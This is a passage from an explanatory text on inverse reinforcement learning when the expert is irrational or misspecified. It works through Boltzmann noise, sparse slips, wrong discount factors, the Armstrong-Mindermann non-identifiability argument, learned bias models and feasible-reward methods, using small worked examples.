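In the snack example, suppose the meal is worth 2 and the person has a discount factor of 0.5 and α = 5. They value the meal at 0.25 and take the snack 98 per cent of the time. A learner given the correct α and snack value, but with γ set to 0.9, will estimate that the meal is worth 0.34. More observations would only concentrate the posterior around this wrong value. Changing α̂ can't correct the error, because with γ = 0.9, any positive α̂ predicts that the person will usually choose a meal worth more than 1.37 over the snack.

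The learner may not need to know the bias exactly. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. It also did better when it mistook one kind of myopia for the other, such as a low discount factor for a short planning horizon. In the snack example, a learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.6 would estimate the meal's value at 1.16, which is still too low but much closer to 2. These experiments all used simulated people, mostly in very small environments, so they don't establish how well simple bias models describe real people.

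### Occasional slips

Bajgar and colleagues point out that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can use any model of the expert that gives a likelihood. One alternative to the Boltzmann rule is the sparse-noise model of Zheng and colleagues (2014), in which the expert behaves rationally apart from rare deviations. A simple version of this idea mixes two rules:

$$p(a \mid s, R) = (1 - \varepsilon)\, p_\alpha(a \mid s, R) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}$$

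Here $p_\alpha$ is the Boltzmann rule with a high α, ε is the rate of slips, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The 90 per cent rule that Christiano and colleagues used has the same form.

This model discounts only the actions that fit badly, whereas lowering α discounts all of them. Suppose a person at the junction has α = 5 and either prefers the café by 1 or is indifferent. Under the Boltzmann rule, a right turn divides the odds of the preference over indifference by 75. With a slip rate of 10 per cent, it divides them by only about 9, because a right turn by someone who prefers the café has a probability of 0.89 of being a slip. However large α was, the factor could never exceed 10.

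But the model still treats slips as independent, so if someone wrongly believes the café has closed and turns right three times, the odds are divided by about 700. Sparse noise is a good model of occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong key, but not of a lasting false belief.

### A wrong discount factor or transition model

An error in α does not change the ranking of policies, at least under the conditions of the theorem in the last section. This guarantee does not extend to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any difference between the expert's discount factor and the learner's, however small, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1 unless actions have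 no effect on the next state. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between two rewards, after removing differences in shaping and scale. They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities. Their longer paper adds that the inferred reward may not even have the same optimal policies as the true one.

The reason is the same as when a learner transfers a reward to a new discount factor. Potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor the learner assumed. The behaviour can't rule out a large amount of it, but a prior that bounds the rewards can. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards for this reason, but warn that the set must still contain the true reward.

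Small errors can still matter with a restricted set, because they compound over time. If a person with a discount factor of 0.89 compares a snack now with a meal three steps later, a learner that assumes 0.9 will underestimate the meal's value by 3 per cent. If the meal comes after 100 steps, the learner's estimate will be a third of the true value.

The learner should interpret the expert's actions using the transition probabilities that the expert plans with, even if they are wrong. A learner who knows that a café is open will misinterpret someone who avoids it because they think it has closed. Even a small difference between the learner's model and the expert's can change a decision if the stakes are large. Suppose a person is indifferent to betting on a fair coin, but the learner thinks it lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The learner could explain the indifference with a reward of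 98 for heads and −102 for tails. An apprentice that used this reward with the true odds would value the bet at −2 and accept a certain loss of 1 to avoid it.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous model of the expert, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the reward. Such an error can matter little to an apprentice, because their measure ignores the size of rewards. At the junction, a slight preference for the café and an equally slight preference for the library are as far apart as two rewards can be by this measure, but they produce almost identical behaviour, and an apprentice that confused them would lose almost nothing.

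### Learning the reward and the way of choosing together

Every fixed model of the expert is wrong to some degree, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't learn the model from the same behaviour as the reward without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

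Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return π. If the person at the junction always turns left, each of these pairs fits perfectly:

- the person wants to go to the café and chooses well;
- the person wants nothing and turns left regardless;
- the person values turning left for its own sake and takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward;
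- the person wants to go to the library and always picks the worst option.

If the first pair is true but the apprentice assumes the last, it will do the opposite of what the person wants. More data can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if any reward function is possible, every policy open to the apprentice risks at least half the greatest possible loss.

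Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this doesn't single out the right one. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. A few extra lines can make it compute the policy and then output a planner that always returns this policy, along with a reward of zero. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the most sensible explanation. Similarly, a few lines can reverse the sign of the reward and define a new planner $-p$ that reverses it back:

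$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So the true reward and its opposite are about equally simple. A prior that favours short programs gives the two pairs similar probabilities, and the likelihood never changes their ratio because both pairs fit the policy exactly.

They also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify exactly how strong each human bias is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples from psychology, and the argument about the reversed reward doesn't depend on it. Both arguments depend on the programming language, since in a contrived language any chosen pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

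The Boltzmann likelihood avoids the reversed reward by assuming that α is positive. At the junction, α = −1 with the reward $(0, 1)$ predicts the same behaviour as α = 1 with $(1, 0)$. A prior that allows only positive values of α therefore assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption, because observation alone can't establish it. They note that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, which suggests that people share such assumptions. They suggest looking for the smallest set of assumptions that would let a learner infer the rest from data.

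### Learning a person's biases

Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions. One is that the learner knows the reward in some tasks, which lets it calibrate a whole planner rather than a single number. If the learner knows that someone wants to go to the café and sees them turn towards it, it can reject the planner that always picks the worst option. The learner must still assume that the person plans the same way when the reward is unknown. The other assumption is that the person is close to optimal, so the learner starts from an optimal planner and departs from it only as far as the behaviour requires.

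The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. On tasks with known rewards, the learner first adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network reproduces the behaviour in the remaining tasks. The experiments used simulated people with several biases, including one who gives in to a small reward on the way to a larger one, and one who foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier path to avoid it.

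Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt performance far more than modelling the bias helped, even when the learner was given some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

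A Bayesian learner can do this by putting a prior on a short list of expert models $M$ and averaging over them:

$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R) \sum_M p(M)\, p(D \mid R, M)$$

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's unrestricted planners, the models on such a list can make different, testable predictions. With α = 5, the person who chose the snack 98 per cent of the time could be impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a meal worth 2, or patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a meal worth 0.34. The learner can separate these explanations by offering the same meal after one step instead of three. The impatient person would choose it half the time, and the patient one only 3 per cent of the time. But if the person's actual bias isn't on the list, the learner may still become confident in a wrong answer.

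### Feasible rewards without an optimal expert

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling how experts make mistakes. They assume only an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much return demonstrator $k$ loses compared with the best policy. Let $d_k$ list how often this demonstrator visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1. A reward function is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

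$$\max_d\; R \cdot d \;-\; R \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k$$

where the maximum runs over the visit frequencies of all possible policies. Each demonstrator adds constraints, so the set of feasible rewards can only shrink. Nothing in the formula requires the mistakes to be random. A demonstrator can be consistently impatient as long as the limit covers what their impatience costs.

The limit depends on the scale of the rewards, just as α does, so Kim and colleagues require all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Suppose a person at the junction turns left 75 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.1. If the café is better, they lose a quarter of the difference, so $x - y$ can be at most 0.4. If the library is better, they lose three quarters of it, so $y - x$ can be at most 0.13. All rewards between these limits remain feasible, and the method does not assign probabilities to them.

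Indifference, meaning a constant reward, is always feasible because no policy loses anything under it. To avoid selecting it, Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. At the junction this gives the café 0.7 and the library 0.3, which is at the edge of the feasible range. Halving the limit would halve the difference between the two values. Ng and Russell's program also tended to select rewards at the edge of the allowed range. Because a constant reward is always feasible, a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward without producing a contradiction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest tuning them.

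The method is most useful when each demonstrator knows something that the others don't. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest, so with all 20 demonstrators, 19 ignored any given portal. A likelihood-based learner would treat that as evidence against using it. They measured how much return the truly optimal policy lost under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The maximum-entropy method also used α = 1 for every demonstrator, so the test doesn't show how well a learner would do if it estimated α.

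Another of their tests doesn't favour constant rewards. They trained a small language model to evaluate solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model compared a fully correct solution with one that had at most one error. A constant reward would get half of these comparisons right. With their method, the model chose the correct solution 64 per cent of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75 per cent after learning from all five. With the maximum-entropy method, the average was 32 per cent, because the model had learned to reward the mistakes that most of the demonstrators made.
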